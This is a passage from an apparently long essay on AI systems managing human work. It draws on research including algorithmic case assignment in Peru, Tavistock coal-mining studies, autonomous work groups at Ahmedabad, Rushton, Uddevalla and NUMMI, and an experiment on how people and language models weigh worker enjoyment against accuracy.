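The studies of fairness mostly held the quality of the decisions constant or varied it deliberately. When software replaces a manager in a real workplace, it also replaces the manager's knowledge of the staff.

Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, studied algorithmic case assignment at Peru's environmental enforcement agency in the second half of 2023. Legal analysts there handle cases against companies, and a case that takes too long expires. Managers continued to assign cases to some analysts, while an algorithm assigned them to others. The algorithm used each case's complexity, deadline and expected time for each stage to fill the analysts' lists and even out their workloads. Separately, the researchers added suggested completion dates to some randomly chosen cases.

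The data covered 95 analysts and 1,405 cases. Analysts finished about 40 per cent of manager-assigned cases on time. The share was about 5 percentage points lower for cases the algorithm assigned. Suggested dates raised the share by about 4 points, mainly for cases managers had assigned. Fines and appeals were much the same throughout, so the faster analysts were probably not working less carefully.

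The managers had been giving complex cases to experienced people. They knew who wrote well, who understood a given industry and who was reliable under pressure, and none of this was in the agency's data. The test was also hard for the algorithm because the agency was taking on dozens of temporary analysts and had not yet hired 34 of them when it ran the program. A modern AI agent that could read everyone's past reports might have done better. Still, in the most successful combination, managers assigned the cases and software only suggested dates, which the analysts were free to ignore.

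### From coordination to compliance

Interviews can reveal changes that a completion rate doesn't measure. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers who had each used a workplace AI system for at least three months. Five of them worked with systems that directed what people did: two crew members at a multinational chain, a supply chain analyst, a marketing manager and a recruiting director.

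Before the systems arrived, these workers settled many questions by talking to managers and colleagues. Afterwards, they were expected to follow the AI's output, and had to explain why if they didn't. The recruiting director could formally still refuse a recommendation, but said that once one appeared, "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending".

In Aghion and Tirole's model, the principal follows advice because the adviser is well informed. The recruiting director described following a system's advice partly because only disagreeing took effort. A system can gain real authority this way even when its advice is mediocre.

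One crew member wondered why the same colleague always worked at the bar and suspected that the system favoured faster workers, but could not find out. Explaining a single shift would not have helped much, because the complaint was about a pattern over many weeks. The crew member also missed contact with managers and co-workers, since there was now less reason to speak to them. This was a loss of social support, a factor in later versions of Karasek's model.

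The supply chain analyst took the opposite view, that people who ignored the system's output disrupted the work of everyone who depended on them. Any method of coordination, including a human manager's rota, requires some compliance. The workers had lost a way to question the plan and get it changed.

Loan officers and bankers in the same study had a related problem. Software approved or refused their customers' applications, and they had to explain refusals they had not made and did not understand. Lee and colleagues describe workers in this position as accountable for decisions they no longer have the authority to make. The study shows how this can happen, but it included too few interviews to estimate how often it does.

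### Short experiments and long jobs

The Minecraft experiment took about 40 minutes, the captioning task an average of 75 minutes, and the main Alibaba experiment 15 days. Most participants in these studies were not at risk of losing a regular job. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) finds that over 70 per cent of experiments on AI at work use simple, well-defined tasks, which leaves out much of what professionals do.

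Over a year, an employer whose warehouse pickers speed up by 16 per cent may also make the new speed the target, so a change that felt fair in the first fortnight becomes a heavier workload. Workers who dislike the arrangement leave, so a later survey mostly covers those who can tolerate it. Others compare their pay and complain together, which the Minecraft players could not do. Skills fade over months or years, as Bainbridge observed of plant operators, and heart disease takes even longer to develop.

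The long studies are limited because nearly all the managers in them were human. Kivimäki and colleagues could follow people for years because they used data from older jobs. Nobody has yet followed a large group of workers for years under an AI agent that plans, assigns and accepts their work, because such agents are so new.

Obedience can also wear off. The crew member who missed talking to coworkers told Lee and colleagues that staff followed the system for a while after each visit from someone checking that they were using it, then went back to working as they liked. Researchers running an hour-long experiment could easily have seen only the obedience.

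## Joint optimization of technology and work

Britain's newly nationalised coal industry was mechanising its mines in the late 1940s, but Trist recalls that productivity did not keep pace. Men were leaving for factory jobs, and those who stayed missed about a fifth of their shifts. Researchers from the Tavistock Institute went underground to find out why. Their studies show in unusual detail what can happen when a planner divides a job to suit a machine.

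### From the pair to the longwall

Before mechanisation, a typical team was two miners, sometimes with a helper to move the coal tubs. They had their own short stretch of coal face and did the whole job, from cutting and loading the coal to propping up the roof. Trist and Bamforth's 1951 article describes pairs who chose each other, made their own agreement with management and set their own pace. Some stayed together for years, and if one man died or was badly hurt, the other might look after his family. Because the teams worked separately, a problem in one place hardly delayed the others. Teams also competed, sometimes unfairly, for a limited supply of tubs.

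Coal-cutting machines and conveyors let miners work one continuous face up to 200 yards long, called a longwall. A crew of about 40 men worked it in a cycle of three shifts. On the first shift, men used machines to cut under the coal and drilled holes for explosives. On the second, others moved the conveyor forward and enlarged the tunnels that led to the face. On the third, about 20 fillers shovelled coal onto the conveyor, each from his own stretch of the face. Each man had one task, and each shift depended on the work of the previous one.

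Trist and Bamforth saw the effects most clearly among the fillers. A filler whose stretch had a bad roof or badly cut coal had to deal with it alone, and the men who had cut the coal had already gone home. Some miners coped by forming cliques that helped only their own members, while others looked after themselves and tried to get the easier stretches. Each shift blamed the others, and men took days off to recover. Talking About Organizations' *34*, a podcast episode on the article, stresses that no person or team could now see the whole task. Managers could not watch the whole operation either, so the mines added layers of supervision.

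The article could not show whether the trouble came from the machines or from the way managers had divided the work. That would require comparing two crews that used the same machines but were organised differently. Bamforth, a former miner, had already found a promising case while visiting his old colliery in Yorkshire. In a new seam called the Haighmoor, the men had proposed their own staffing plan, with their union's support. Small groups swapped jobs and shifts and needed little supervision, much as the old hand-working teams had.

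### Two crews with the same machines

In *Alternative Work Organizations*, a revised version of two chapters of their 1963 book *Organizational Choice*, Trist, Higgin and colleagues compared two longwall crews at neighbouring pits. Both crews worked the same seam, used the same cutting technology and had the same tasks. The conventional crew had 14 groups, each with one main task and its own pay. The other crew was "composite", the local word for a single team that shared all the tasks and divided one pay packet equally. Its members rotated between jobs and shifts under a system they had worked out themselves.

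| | Conventional crew | Composite crew |
|---|---|---|
| Face workers | 38 | 41 |
| Groups with separate pay | 14 | 1 |
| Main tasks per man, on average | 1.0 | 3.6 |
| Time spent on work outside the cycle | 32% | 0.5% at most |
| Cycles running late after the filling shift | 69% | 5% |
| Absence, all causes | 20.0% | 8.2% |
| Absence with no reason given | 4.3% | 0.4% |
| Output per man per shift | 3.5 tons | 5.3 tons |
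| Output as a share of estimated potential | 78% | 95% |

Much of the difference came from what the researchers called "made work". The conventional cuttermen earned their money by the yard, so they didn't much mind leaving awkward coal for the fillers to dig out. The fillers earned theirs by the ton and took little care over how they set the roof supports, which the next shift's "pullers" had to work around when they moved the conveyor. The fillers also left an average of 11 per cent of the coal on the face, and the pullers had to shovel it before starting their own job. The crew spent 32 per cent of its time outside the cycle. Only 7 points of that were unavoidable. The other 25 were spent on work that one group had created for another, and nobody objected because the mine paid extra for it.

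The composite crew had no reason to do this. Up to 42 per cent of its earnings depended on output, and its basic wage already covered any extra work. A shift that finished early started the next task, which put the cycle ahead of schedule 22 per cent of the time. The conventional crew was never ahead, because the next task belonged to another group.

Supervisors' jobs changed too. On the conventional face, they spent much of their time haggling over a price list of 170 items. The composite crew's list had seven, so its supervisors could attend to safety and supplies. The colliery manager told the researchers, "Now, I don't know that I have these faces in my pit." Some supervisors felt at first that their jobs had vanished, and one of the three officials in charge of the shifts was indeed no longer needed.

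The composite crew produced 51 per cent more per man, but its coal was 26 inches thick, against 21 inches on the conventional face, and it had a better haulage system. The researchers therefore compared each crew's output with an estimate of what its own face could yield. The conventional crew reached 67 per cent of its potential, or 78 per cent after a full allowance for the haulage. That allowance is generous, because the haulage was bad partly for lack of maintenance. Managers kept sending the repairmen to help crews that had fallen behind.

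The ratio of 95 to 78 is an advantage of about 22 per cent. Trist later gave it as 25 per cent and described the two faces as similar in every respect except work organisation, which is a stronger claim than the original chapters support. The absence figures need no such adjustment, but they also come from only one crew of each kind. Trist and colleagues expected some conventional crews to outperform some composite ones, and regarded their result as evidence of the effect's direction but not its size.

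The comparison also mixes several causes. The composite crew rotated jobs, ran its own affairs, shared its pay and had picked its own members, and any of these could have helped. Comparing it with a second composite crew removes some of the doubt. The two crews worked adjacent faces with the same machines and pay agreement, and both had chosen their members and allocated their own jobs, but most men in the second crew had settled into one main task and one workplace.

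For most of the 20 months, the two crews performed similarly. The rotating crew extracted 2 or 3 per cent more of the available coal and had an absence rate of 8 per cent, against 10 for the crew with fixed jobs and 12 for the whole pit. Then the seam grew thinner and stonier, and the work became much heavier. One-day absences doubled in the crew with fixed jobs but did not change significantly in the rotating crew. When a fixed-job shift inherited a backlog, it tried to clear all of it before going home. Men in the rotating crew had worked every shift and knew what each could manage, so they let a backlog take two or three shifts to clear.

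### An invented example

Joint optimization means designing the technical and social systems together for the best combined result, instead of perfecting one and fitting the other to it. A small model with made-up numbers shows why the two approaches can lead to different designs.

Let f stand for how finely a designer divides the work. At f = 0 everyone does a whole job, and at f = 1 everyone does a single narrow task. Narrow tasks suit the machine, which can run at a speed of 100 + 40f units a day. They also cause waiting, mistakes and absence, so the workplace achieves only a share of that speed, 1 − 0.5f². The square means that the first few divisions do little harm and later ones do more. Daily output is

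(100 + 40f)(1 − 0.5f²).

| Fragmentation (f) | Machine speed | Share achieved | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100% | 100 |
| 1/3 | 113 | 94% | 107 |
| 2/3 | 127 | 78% | 99 |
| 1 | 140 | 50% | 70 |

An engineer who considers only the machine chooses f = 1 and gets the worst result in the table. Output is highest where the speed gained from a little more fragmentation equals the speed wasted. The slope of the output formula, 40 − 100f − 60f², is zero at f = 1/3. This level of fragmentation also produces more than whole jobs do, so joint optimization does not always favour the broadest possible job.

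The engineer might keep f = 1 and try to recover the lost output with supervisors and bonuses. To match an output of 107, these measures would have to raise the share achieved from 50 per cent to more than 76 per cent, and the supervisors would have to be paid. The managers of the conventional coal face were in a similar position, because they regularly had to send extra men to help the crew finish its cycle. The composite crew never needed this help.

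### Two of Cherns's principles

In 1976 Albert Cherns, an associate of the Tavistock Institute, condensed this research into nine design principles, which Mumford lists in *Socio-Technical Design*. Two of them deal directly with who decides what in daily work.

"Minimal critical specification" means that a designer should specify only what is essential. In practice, this usually means giving a group a clear objective and letting its members choose the method. The composite crew had a production schedule, a pay agreement and a list of jobs to fill, but the men decided who would fill them. The hard part is deciding what is essential. A rule about roof supports clearly qualifies, while a rule about who works with whom probably does not, and whoever decides keeps a good deal of power. Under the contract-first rule of Tomašev and colleagues, which requires every piece to be verifiable, much more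 tends to count as essential.

Cherns's other principle concerns variances, which are departures from the plan, such as a late delivery or a fall of stone. If people cannot prevent a variance, they should control it as close as possible to where it arises, and the group that meets the problem should solve it instead of passing it to a supervisor. When the composite crew fell behind, it sped up or did the most urgent tasks first. In the conventional crew, only management could respond to a delay, because no group was allowed to do another's work.

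People can follow this principle only if they have the skills and the information to act. Beth, the courier, could do nothing about the café's closing time because she did not know about Carla's errand. Another of Cherns's principles requires that information go first to the people who need it for their work. Mumford observes that in many companies, information about a group's efficiency goes to its managers instead.

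### When the technology can redesign the jobs

The technical system in the coal studies consisted of a cutting machine, a conveyor and a timetable. Only people could reorganise the crew, and managers and the union spent a year negotiating over composite working. An AI agent that assigns work is part of the technical system, but it also does the job of the engineer who designs that system, and it can redefine everyone's tasks within hours.

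Cherns's last principle, "incompletion", holds that design never ends because conditions keep changing, so frequent redesign is not a fault in itself. But people need time, as the rotating miners had, to learn a job and what their colleagues can do. An agent that changes the jobs every day may prevent them from learning either.

A capable agent could also change the answer to the invented example. Fragmentation caused heavy losses underground largely because nobody could coordinate 14 groups well. Software can easily administer a 170-item price list, and it might detect that the fillers were leaving work for the pullers. If good coordination cuts the loss at f = 1 from 50 per cent to 10, the share achieved becomes 1 − 0.1f², and full fragmentation yields 126, more than any other design. With these formulas, full fragmentation is the best design whenever the loss at f = 1 is 12.5 per cent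 or less.

This weakens a common argument for whole jobs, that they pay for themselves, because they may do so only while coordination is poor. Present agents do not seem to coordinate well enough to change that, given Luna's trouble with its own staff schedule, and no software can coordinate around facts that nobody reports to it. But the case for discretion would be more secure if it did not depend on AI managers continuing to coordinate poorly.

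Joint optimization was always about more than output. Mumford writes that the social and the technical should have equal weight whenever possible. In the model, a designer could deduct points for the effects of narrow work on the people doing it, with the full deduction at f = 1 and proportionally less below that. If good coordination has cut the loss to 10 per cent, full fragmentation stays best with a deduction of up to 8 points. With 20 points, the best f is about 0.7, and with 40 it is zero. Nobody can determine the right deduction from production records, so somebody has to choose it, and under role inversion that may be the AI.

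### What a worker's enjoyment is worth

In 1973, Herbert Simon asked whether a society should deliberately give up some efficiency to make work enjoyable. *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work* (Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues, 2026) starts from his question and measures how people and language models make this choice.

In their first experiment, 200 Americans played managers who had to assign each of a series of projects to either a human worker or an AI. For each project, they saw the difference in expected accuracy between the human and the AI, from −35 to 35 points, and how much more or less the human would enjoy the project than their usual work, from −100 to 100. Each participant made 63 decisions.

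Participants considered both accuracy and enjoyment. On average, it took about 3.5 points of enjoyment to offset one point of accuracy. If the AI was 10 points more accurate, a typical participant would still give the project to the human if the human would enjoy it at least 35 points more than their usual work. Displeasure counted for more than pleasure. On average, participants would give up one point of accuracy to spare someone 3.0 points of displeasure or to give someone 4.1 points of enjoyment.

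A second experiment, with 600 new participants, labelled each project as low, medium or high stakes. The exchange rate rose from 3.0 points of enjoyment per point of accuracy at low stakes to 4.0 at medium and 6.1 at high. Participants gave the worker's enjoyment less weight as the stakes rose, but still gave it some weight at high stakes.

Collins and colleagues then gave the same decisions to 21 language models, 40 times each. Most models also gave up some accuracy for the worker's sake, but they differed widely. In the version without stakes, the exchange rates of 13 models differed significantly from people's, and eight of those models gave enjoyment less weight than people did. Grok 4.20 mostly chose the human only when the human was both better at the task and happy to do it.

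The models reacted much more strongly to the stakes than people did. Between low and high stakes, people's exchange rate rose by about 3 points, while the models' median rise was about 18. At low stakes, 17 of the 21 models gave enjoyment more weight than people did, but at high stakes 19 gave it less. Five of those 19, including GPT-6.1 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, chose the more accurate worker every time accuracy and enjoyment conflicted. Of the ten models whose amount of reasoning could be measured, nine reasoned less when the stakes were high, perhaps because "pick the more accurate one" is a simple rule.

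How such a model treats its workers would depend heavily on who tells it how high the stakes are. An owner who describes every order as critical could make the model stop considering the workers' enjoyment without mentioning it. Replacing the model, as Andon Labs apparently did with Luna, could have a similar effect.

People recruited online made these choices about imaginary workers, and the models might respond differently to other instructions. Real managers rarely know how much somebody will enjoy a task. The set-up also excludes the main discovery of the coal studies, where lower absence and higher output came together. Participants were told that the accuracy figure already allowed for the worker's effort, so a more enjoyable job could not lead to better work. The experiments therefore measure how much a manager would sacrifice for a worker, while joint optimization begins with a search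 for a design that requires less sacrifice.

### Comfort and authority

An AI manager might be able to find such designs by itself. It could track absence, ask people which tasks wear them out, try several rotations and keep the best. It might well do this better than human managers. The managers of the conventional coal face thought it was normal, and when Trist and colleagues first presented their results, the managers did not believe that the way they had organised the crew could be to blame.

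The comparison of the two composite crews supports this view. Both had the authority to arrange their own work, but one used it to settle into fixed jobs, which made its members more likely to miss work when conditions got worse. An AI that imposed rotation on that crew might have spared the men some sick days and accidents, which is more than a gain in comfort.

An imposed rota would not give the workers any decision rights, though, because the AI would still decide who does what, even if it decided better. This can matter in practice. When the roof was bad, the rotating crew restricted its own rotation, put its most experienced men on the crucial jobs and kept anyone unfit away from them. To do the same, an AI would have to know who was unfit, and a miner might tell his workmates about a bad back but hide it from the system that decides his shifts and pay.

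The workers' position would also be less secure. The composite crew's arrangements were based on an agreement that management had signed, whereas a considerate rota from an AI depends on how much weight the AI's instructions or training give to the workers' welfare. Somebody else can change that weight without telling the workers.

Under Cherns's first principle, "compatibility", the way people design a workplace has to fit its purpose, so a democratic workplace needs a democratic design process. *Our Evolving Heritage of STSD*, a history of sociotechnical systems design, concludes from this that people must have a chance to help design the jobs they will do. An AI that jointly optimizes technology and work without the workers' input fails this requirement, however good the jobs are. A reader who cares only about health, pay and output need not accept the requirement, because it rests on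 the view that having a say is valuable in itself. The coal studies cannot prove that view, since the crews that had a say also had better jobs than the conventional crews.

Miners, not engineers, worked out the composite system, and part of its advantage was that it needed fewer managers. An AI that took joint optimization seriously would sometimes have to conclude that a crew should assign its own work, and stop assigning it for them. Collins and colleagues did not offer their models that option. An agent could hand over the assignment of work only if the owner allowed it, and the owner could later reverse the decision.

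Owners may have reasons to refuse. According to Trist, the National Coal Board received a report on the Durham results in 1958 and did not dispute them, but it was busy closing uneconomic pits and did not want to upset its dealings with the union. Some years earlier, the regional board responsible for the Haighmoor seam had stopped the research there because it feared how power would shift if groups of miners became more autonomous, at a time when it was trying to tighten managerial control.

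## Autonomous work groups and the evidence on them

The miners who ran the Haighmoor seam had formed an autonomous work group, a team that is responsible for a whole task and decides for itself who does what and how. The coal studies covered only a few crews in one industry, so their results could be peculiar to mining. Between the 1950s and the 1990s, companies tried similar groups in a weaving mill, an American coal mine, a confectionery factory and a car plant.

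Most of these groups are only partly autonomous. The table shows who usually holds each of the eight decision rights, with examples from the trials.

| Decision right | Who usually holds it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The owner | Volvo chose which cars its Uddevalla teams built |
| Targets | Managers, sometimes after bargaining | The confectionery groups had production targets to meet |
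| Decomposition | The group, within its own task | Uddevalla teams divided up the assembly of a whole car |
| Assignment | The group | Miners at Rushton swapped jobs without the usual formal bids |
| Method | The group, within safety and quality rules | Uddevalla teams rearranged their own workplaces for each new model |
| Pace | The group, within its targets | Confectionery workers arranged their own breaks |
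| Acceptance | Shared | Uddevalla workers inspected one another's work, and Volvo audited the cars |
| Stopping | The owner, for the work as a whole | Volvo closed Uddevalla |

An autonomous group manages its own work but rarely decides the work's purpose or how much is enough. Such a group could exist under an AI manager, like the painting crew that is assigned a whole shop to repaint.

The group would also need information. Mumford calls a group semi-autonomous if it has the authority to make decisions but may lack the means, such as a good information system, and self-managing if it has both. If an AI let a group assign its own work but did not share its plan, the group might be unable to assign the work sensibly.

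### The weaving sheds of Ahmedabad

In 1953 Rice, a Tavistock researcher, first visited the Calico Mills in Ahmedabad, India, which employed 9,000 people. One shed had new automatic looms and a very fine division of labour. A weaver watched 24 or 32 looms, while the worker who refilled the looms with thread served 40 to 50, and the one who repaired serious breaks served still more. Because these sets of looms did not match, weavers had to share their helpers, and nobody was responsible for any particular set.

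Rice mentioned, through an interpreter, that a group of workers might take charge of a group of looms. According to Trist, the workers came back the next day with their own scheme and asked the managers for permission to try it. Each small group then ran its own block of looms. Output rose from about 80 per cent of the looms' potential to about 95 per cent, and the share of damaged cloth fell from 32 per cent to about 20 per cent.

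The company later extended the method to its non-automatic sheds. Eric Miller, also of the Tavistock, published a follow-up in 1975. As Trist summarises it, the automatic sheds had kept both the groups and their high performance, so the early gains probably did not come only from novelty or the researchers' attention. The non-automatic sheds had gradually returned to conventional working. Training had lapsed there, new middle managers knew little about how the groups had started, and senior managers had turned to marketing and diversification.

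The workers seem to have valued the arrangement. When the Communist Party of India sent members to the city to agitate against it, the workers stood by their groups even though their families received threats. But other mills did not copy the arrangement. Shankalal Banker, the leader of the city's textile union, told Trist in 1976 that the other owners did not want to share power.

### The Rushton mine

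The evidence from Ahmedabad came mainly from comparing one shed before and after the change. A trial at the Rushton coal mine in Pennsylvania had better controls. In 1973 the presidents of the company and of the United Mine Workers agreed to make the crews in one of the mine's three sections responsible for their own production. *Quality of Work Projects in the 1980's* (Goodman, 1980) lists the changes. The foreman stopped directing production and concentrated on safety. The miners learned one another's jobs, and all received the top rate of pay. Each six-man crew also gained two support workers, who laid track and brought supplies, and everyone had extra training.

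Measuring the effect was difficult because a section can produce more coal simply by having a better roof. Epple, Fidler and Goodman (1977) addressed this in *Estimating Economic Consequences in Organizational Effectiveness Experiments* by using 92 weeks of data, half from before the change and half from after, to estimate how output depended on working time, crew size, delays and physical conditions. In one test, they entered the autonomous section's figures into the equations for the other sections to predict what those sections would have produced with the same resources in the same conditions. If the autonomous section produced significantly more than predicted, its way of working had probably helped.

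Goodman, who led an independent evaluation, reports slight improvements in productivity over three years, along with better attitudes, skills and safety practices. Trist, who belonged to the team that introduced the change, describes the results as comparable to those from the British mines. Goodman's finding deserves more weight. Epple and colleagues point out that people involved in such projects tend to overestimate the results, and that most published claims of higher productivity at the time gave no source for their data.

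The trial ended in a dispute over pay, and the plan to extend the autonomous groups to the whole mine failed. When the mine opened a second autonomous section, several experienced men withdrew their applications at the last moment to stay with a foreman they liked. Inexperienced recruits got the places and the top rate of pay that came with them. This broke no seniority rule, but it angered experienced miners elsewhere in the mine and split the union. The crews could settle their internal affairs, but they had no control over who could join them or what everyone else earned.

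Many other projects of the 1970s had similar histories. Goodman found that most improved job satisfaction and reduced absence, and that about half increased productivity while the rest left it unchanged. Among projects that had started at least five years earlier, he found that at least three-quarters had stopped working, including all those in unionised workplaces. Sponsors had left, newcomers had received no training in the new methods, and the extra responsibility had become less attractive as a reward.

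### The confectionery factory

In 1986 the British psychologists Toby Wall, Nigel Kemp, Paul Jackson and Chris Clegg published one of the most careful trials. A confectionery company had organised a new factory around groups of 8 to 12 people, each responsible for a product line. Group members allocated jobs among themselves, solved local production problems, ordered materials, trained recruits and helped to choose them. Wall and his colleagues followed the workers for two and a half years and compared them with others in the company who had conventional jobs and supervisors.

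People in the groups were more satisfied with the work itself, and this difference lasted. They were also more satisfied with matters such as pay and conditions, but only for a time. The groups had no clear effect on motivation, commitment to the company, mental health or individual performance. The company still saved money because it needed fewer supervisors.

This result challenges the idea that autonomy makes people work better because they like their jobs more. If the main saving from a self-managing group is the supervisor's wages, an owner can now save about as much by replacing the supervisor with software, without letting the group make any decisions.

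### Uddevalla and NUMMI

The best-known dispute about autonomous groups is over how two car plants compare. Volvo's plant at Uddevalla in Sweden, which opened in 1989, had no assembly line. Teams worked in parallel, and each built complete cars. They chose their own new members, decided on their own overtime and often took turns as leader. In California, Toyota and General Motors reopened a General Motors factory in 1984 as a joint venture called NUMMI. It had a conventional assembly line, with tasks that took about a minute each.

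Sandberg (1995), in *Enriching Production*, brought together evidence from both plants.

| | Uddevalla | NUMMI |
|---|---|---|
| Team size | About 10 | 4 or 5, plus a leader |
| Work cycle | 1.5 to 3.5 hours | About 60 seconds |
| Who set the method | Each team | The teams, subject to approval, with one method for all workers and shifts |
| Labour per car | 36 hours of assembly work (October 1992) | 20.8 hours, including salaried staff (1986) |
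| Customer complaints per 100 cars, 1992 | 124 | 83 |
| Absence | About 22%, including long-term disability | About 3% |
| Job satisfaction | Similar to Volvo's conventional plant in Gothenburg | 90% satisfied or very satisfied |

Paul Adler and Robert Cole argued in *Designed for Learning* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 1993) that Uddevalla offered individuals more to learn, but NUMMI learned more as an organisation. At NUMMI, each job took about a minute and everyone did it the same way, so a problem showed up at once and the whole plant could adopt a solution that one person found. A worker at Uddevalla might find a better way to fit a part somewhere in a two-hour cycle, but the plant had no detailed record of the old method to compare it with and no reliable way to pass the new one on.

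NUMMI's workers also did some of the planning that Taylor had reserved for managers. They timed their own jobs with stopwatches, compared methods and wrote down the best one. In 1991 they made more than 10,000 suggestions, and the company adopted over 80 per cent of them. Adler and Cole called this "democratic Taylorism".

In *MIT Sloan Management Review*'s Point/Counterpoint, Christian Berggren, a Swedish researcher who had evaluated Volvo's plants, replied that Adler and Cole were defending an intensified Taylorism as though no alternative existed. He also corrected their claim that Uddevalla had eight teams; it had about 40. His chapter in Sandberg's collection shows that people at the plant also learned quickly, with assembly time falling from 70 hours per car in the first year to 59 by the end of 1990 and 36 by October 1992. Adler and Cole had cited a newspaper's figure of 50 hours.

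By then Uddevalla was about as productive as the Gothenburg assembly line, and American buyers reported fewer faults in its cars. It could also adapt more easily. Training for each year's new model cost 60 per cent less per car than in Gothenburg. The share of cars that Uddevalla built to a customer's order rose from 20 per cent to 70 per cent in about a year, while the time from order to delivery fell from 60 days to 30. A team that builds a whole car can cope with an unusual one without holding up everybody else, as may happen on a line.

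None of this shows that Uddevalla outperformed NUMMI. A new plant should improve quickly, and Gothenburg was easy to outperform because falling sales had left it with far too little work. NUMMI's lead in labour hours is harder to judge because the plants made different cars and counted labour differently. Its lead in quality is clearer, though its cars were also simpler.

The figures on absence and satisfaction are a poor test of the two designs. Swedish sick pay was generous, and NUMMI was strict about attendance. General Motors had previously laid off about 85 per cent of NUMMI's workers, who may have been comparing their new jobs with unemployment. Berggren also points to a Mazda plant in Michigan that used the same principles of job design as NUMMI. A human resources manager there told him it had "a very unhappy workforce". NUMMI's workers may have been content more because their union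 took part in many decisions about the plant than because of the one-minute jobs. Adler and Cole themselves thought Uddevalla would be the more desirable place to work.

### Why Uddevalla closed

Volvo announced in November 1992 that it would close Uddevalla. Adler and Cole agreed with Berggren that poor performance was not the reason. Volvo's sales of large cars had fallen by 30 per cent in three years, and Uddevalla had no body or paint shop. The company expected to save 350 million kronor a year by closing Uddevalla and a second small plant, at Kalmar. Uddevalla's representatives on the study team estimated that closing their plant would save only 50 million.

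Volvo had designed Uddevalla when fewer than 3 per cent of Swedes were unemployed and hardly anyone wanted a job on an assembly line. By 1992 unemployment was rising sharply, and the company no longer needed attractive jobs to fill its factories. The workers had a say in the closure through union representatives on Volvo's board, not through their teams. The representatives supported the closure because it protected jobs in Gothenburg. Volvo announced in 1995 that it would build cars at Uddevalla again by the same method, but by 2007 the factory was making a Volvo convertible on a moving production flow.

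Groups that performed well have lost their autonomy elsewhere too. Trist describes the Standard Motor Company in Coventry, which had only 70 foremen for 12,000 workers in the early 1950s. The workers belonged to 15 "gangs" of 50 to 500 people, which negotiated their own bonuses and decided who did which job. The company paid much higher wages than its rivals, had lower unit costs and increased its market share. Later managers fought the system, in Trist's view because it shared too much power. Trist advocated such groups, but the closure of Uddevalla supports his point that good results do not protect them.

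### Pay, staffing and peer pressure

The most damaging criticism of these trials is that something other than autonomy produced the gains. John Kelly argued this in a 1978 article and in his thesis, *Job redesign*. He attributed the improvements, for all but a minority of employees, to higher pay, tighter control, fewer workers and better methods. He also argued that satisfaction and performance often move separately, and that redesign can cost workers a good deal economically. On this view, job redesign has much in common with the scientific management it was meant to replace.

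Much in the trials supports Kelly. In Ahmedabad, workers and managers negotiated a progressive payment scheme along with the new groups. Rushton gave its crews the top rate of pay, two more members and extra training. The confectionery factory spent less on supervisors, and its workers became happier but did not work any better. Goodman was more sympathetic to such projects, but also found that the ones offering only interesting work as a reward had not succeeded.

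But pay and autonomy may work together. A bonus for a group's results gives its members a reason to help one another, and they can act on that reason only if they are allowed to leave their own work to do someone else's. None of the trials could separate the two effects, because none introduced group pay alone in one place, autonomy alone in another, and both in a third.

*Assessing the Effectiveness of Sociotechnical Interventions* (1989), a meta-analysis of 17 studies, found that results depended on how autonomous the groups were and on whether the change included more pay. Seventeen studies are too few to separate the two influences with much confidence. In a later paper on semi-autonomous teams, Morgeson and colleagues cite three studies with positive results, three with mixed results and one with negative results. They suspect that many organisations adopted teams because they were fashionable,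 and they think the outcome depends on the organisation around the team.

Another criticism is that members of these groups can end up policing one another. James Barker's *Tightening the Iron Cage* (1993) is a study of a small American electronics manufacturer that replaced its supervisors with self-managing teams in 1988. Barker describes how team members first agreed on general values, such as delivering orders on time, which became expectations about how each person should behave. As new people joined, the teams turned these expectations into written rules on matters such as punctuality, and enforced them more strictly than the supervisors had. One worker said he used to be able to relax when the boss was away, but now the whole team was watching him.

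Barker studied only one company, so his work shows how this can happen but not how often it does. The workers had at least made the rules themselves, and a team can relax a rule it has made. But newcomers had no part in making them, and it is harder to complain about colleagues than about a boss. Cooney (2004), in *Empowered self‐management and the design of work teams*, argues that teams that companies call "empowered" often have little autonomy. Their members regulate themselves, but within a system of control that managers direct.

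An AI manager could easily create such a system by setting a target for the group, paying everyone according to the total, and publishing each person's contribution. The members would then have the motive and the information to police one another. At Andon Market, the dismissed employee's colleagues might have objected to the lateness much sooner if it had reduced their pay.

### When local knowledge still counts

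The argument that groups perform better rests largely on Cherns's principle that the people who encounter a problem should solve it, since they notice it first. An AI with sensors weakens this argument, because it may detect the problem as soon as the workers do and can respond within seconds.

How much of the argument still holds depends on the kind of work. The judgements in this table are predictions, because none of the trials involved an AI manager.

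| Work | What the workers know | What an AI could know | Who probably knows more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaving on automatic looms | Which looms have been troublesome lately | Every broken thread, at once, and where each helper is | The AI |
| Picking goods in a large warehouse | Which aisles are blocked | The location of every item and order | The AI |
| Mining under a bad roof | How the roof sounds and feels, and who is tired | Readings of gas, pressure and movement | The workers |
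| Running a small café | What the kitchen can cook and what regulars like | Sales, stock and prices | The workers, for now |
| Assembling cars | Where a part sticks and why | The time and force of each step in every team | Each knows something the other needs |

The automatic looms are the clearest case in which software could remove an advantage of autonomous groups. The Ahmedabad groups replaced an arrangement in which each helper served a different set of looms from the weaver. Software that tracked the whole shed might have sent the nearest free person to each stoppage, and might have done better than fixed groups. The groups would still have had reasons to help one another and look after their looms, but they would no longer have been the only source of information about where help was needed.

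Workers still know best when the important facts are physical, hard to put into words or quick to change. A miner may sense that a roof is unsafe without being able to say why, and an instruction based on a reading from a minute ago may come too late. Cameras and better models will probably make such cases rarer, but sensors have to be installed where the trouble occurs, which requires someone to have foreseen that kind of trouble. An AI is more likely to know best when the facts are already in digital form, when a good decision depends on many sites at once, or when a problem is so rare that no single crew has met it before.

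Some knowledge is local because workers choose not to share it. They may know a faster method but expect that reporting it will only raise their target, as Taylor's workmen did. An AI can learn this knowledge by earning the workers' trust or by watching them closely. Watching is easier, but it removes much of a group's freedom even if the AI never gives an order.

*The Rise and Fall of Autonomous Group Working in the British Coal Mining Industry* (Allsop and Wray, 2012) describes how groups of miners kept much of their autonomy through changes in pay and machinery, but lost it under full automation, which included surveillance that let managers see their work. Managers who can see the work may make better decisions, but they can also enforce decisions that are no better than before, which they could not do when the coal face was out of sight. An AI manager might therefore end a group's autonomy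 well before it knew more than the group did.

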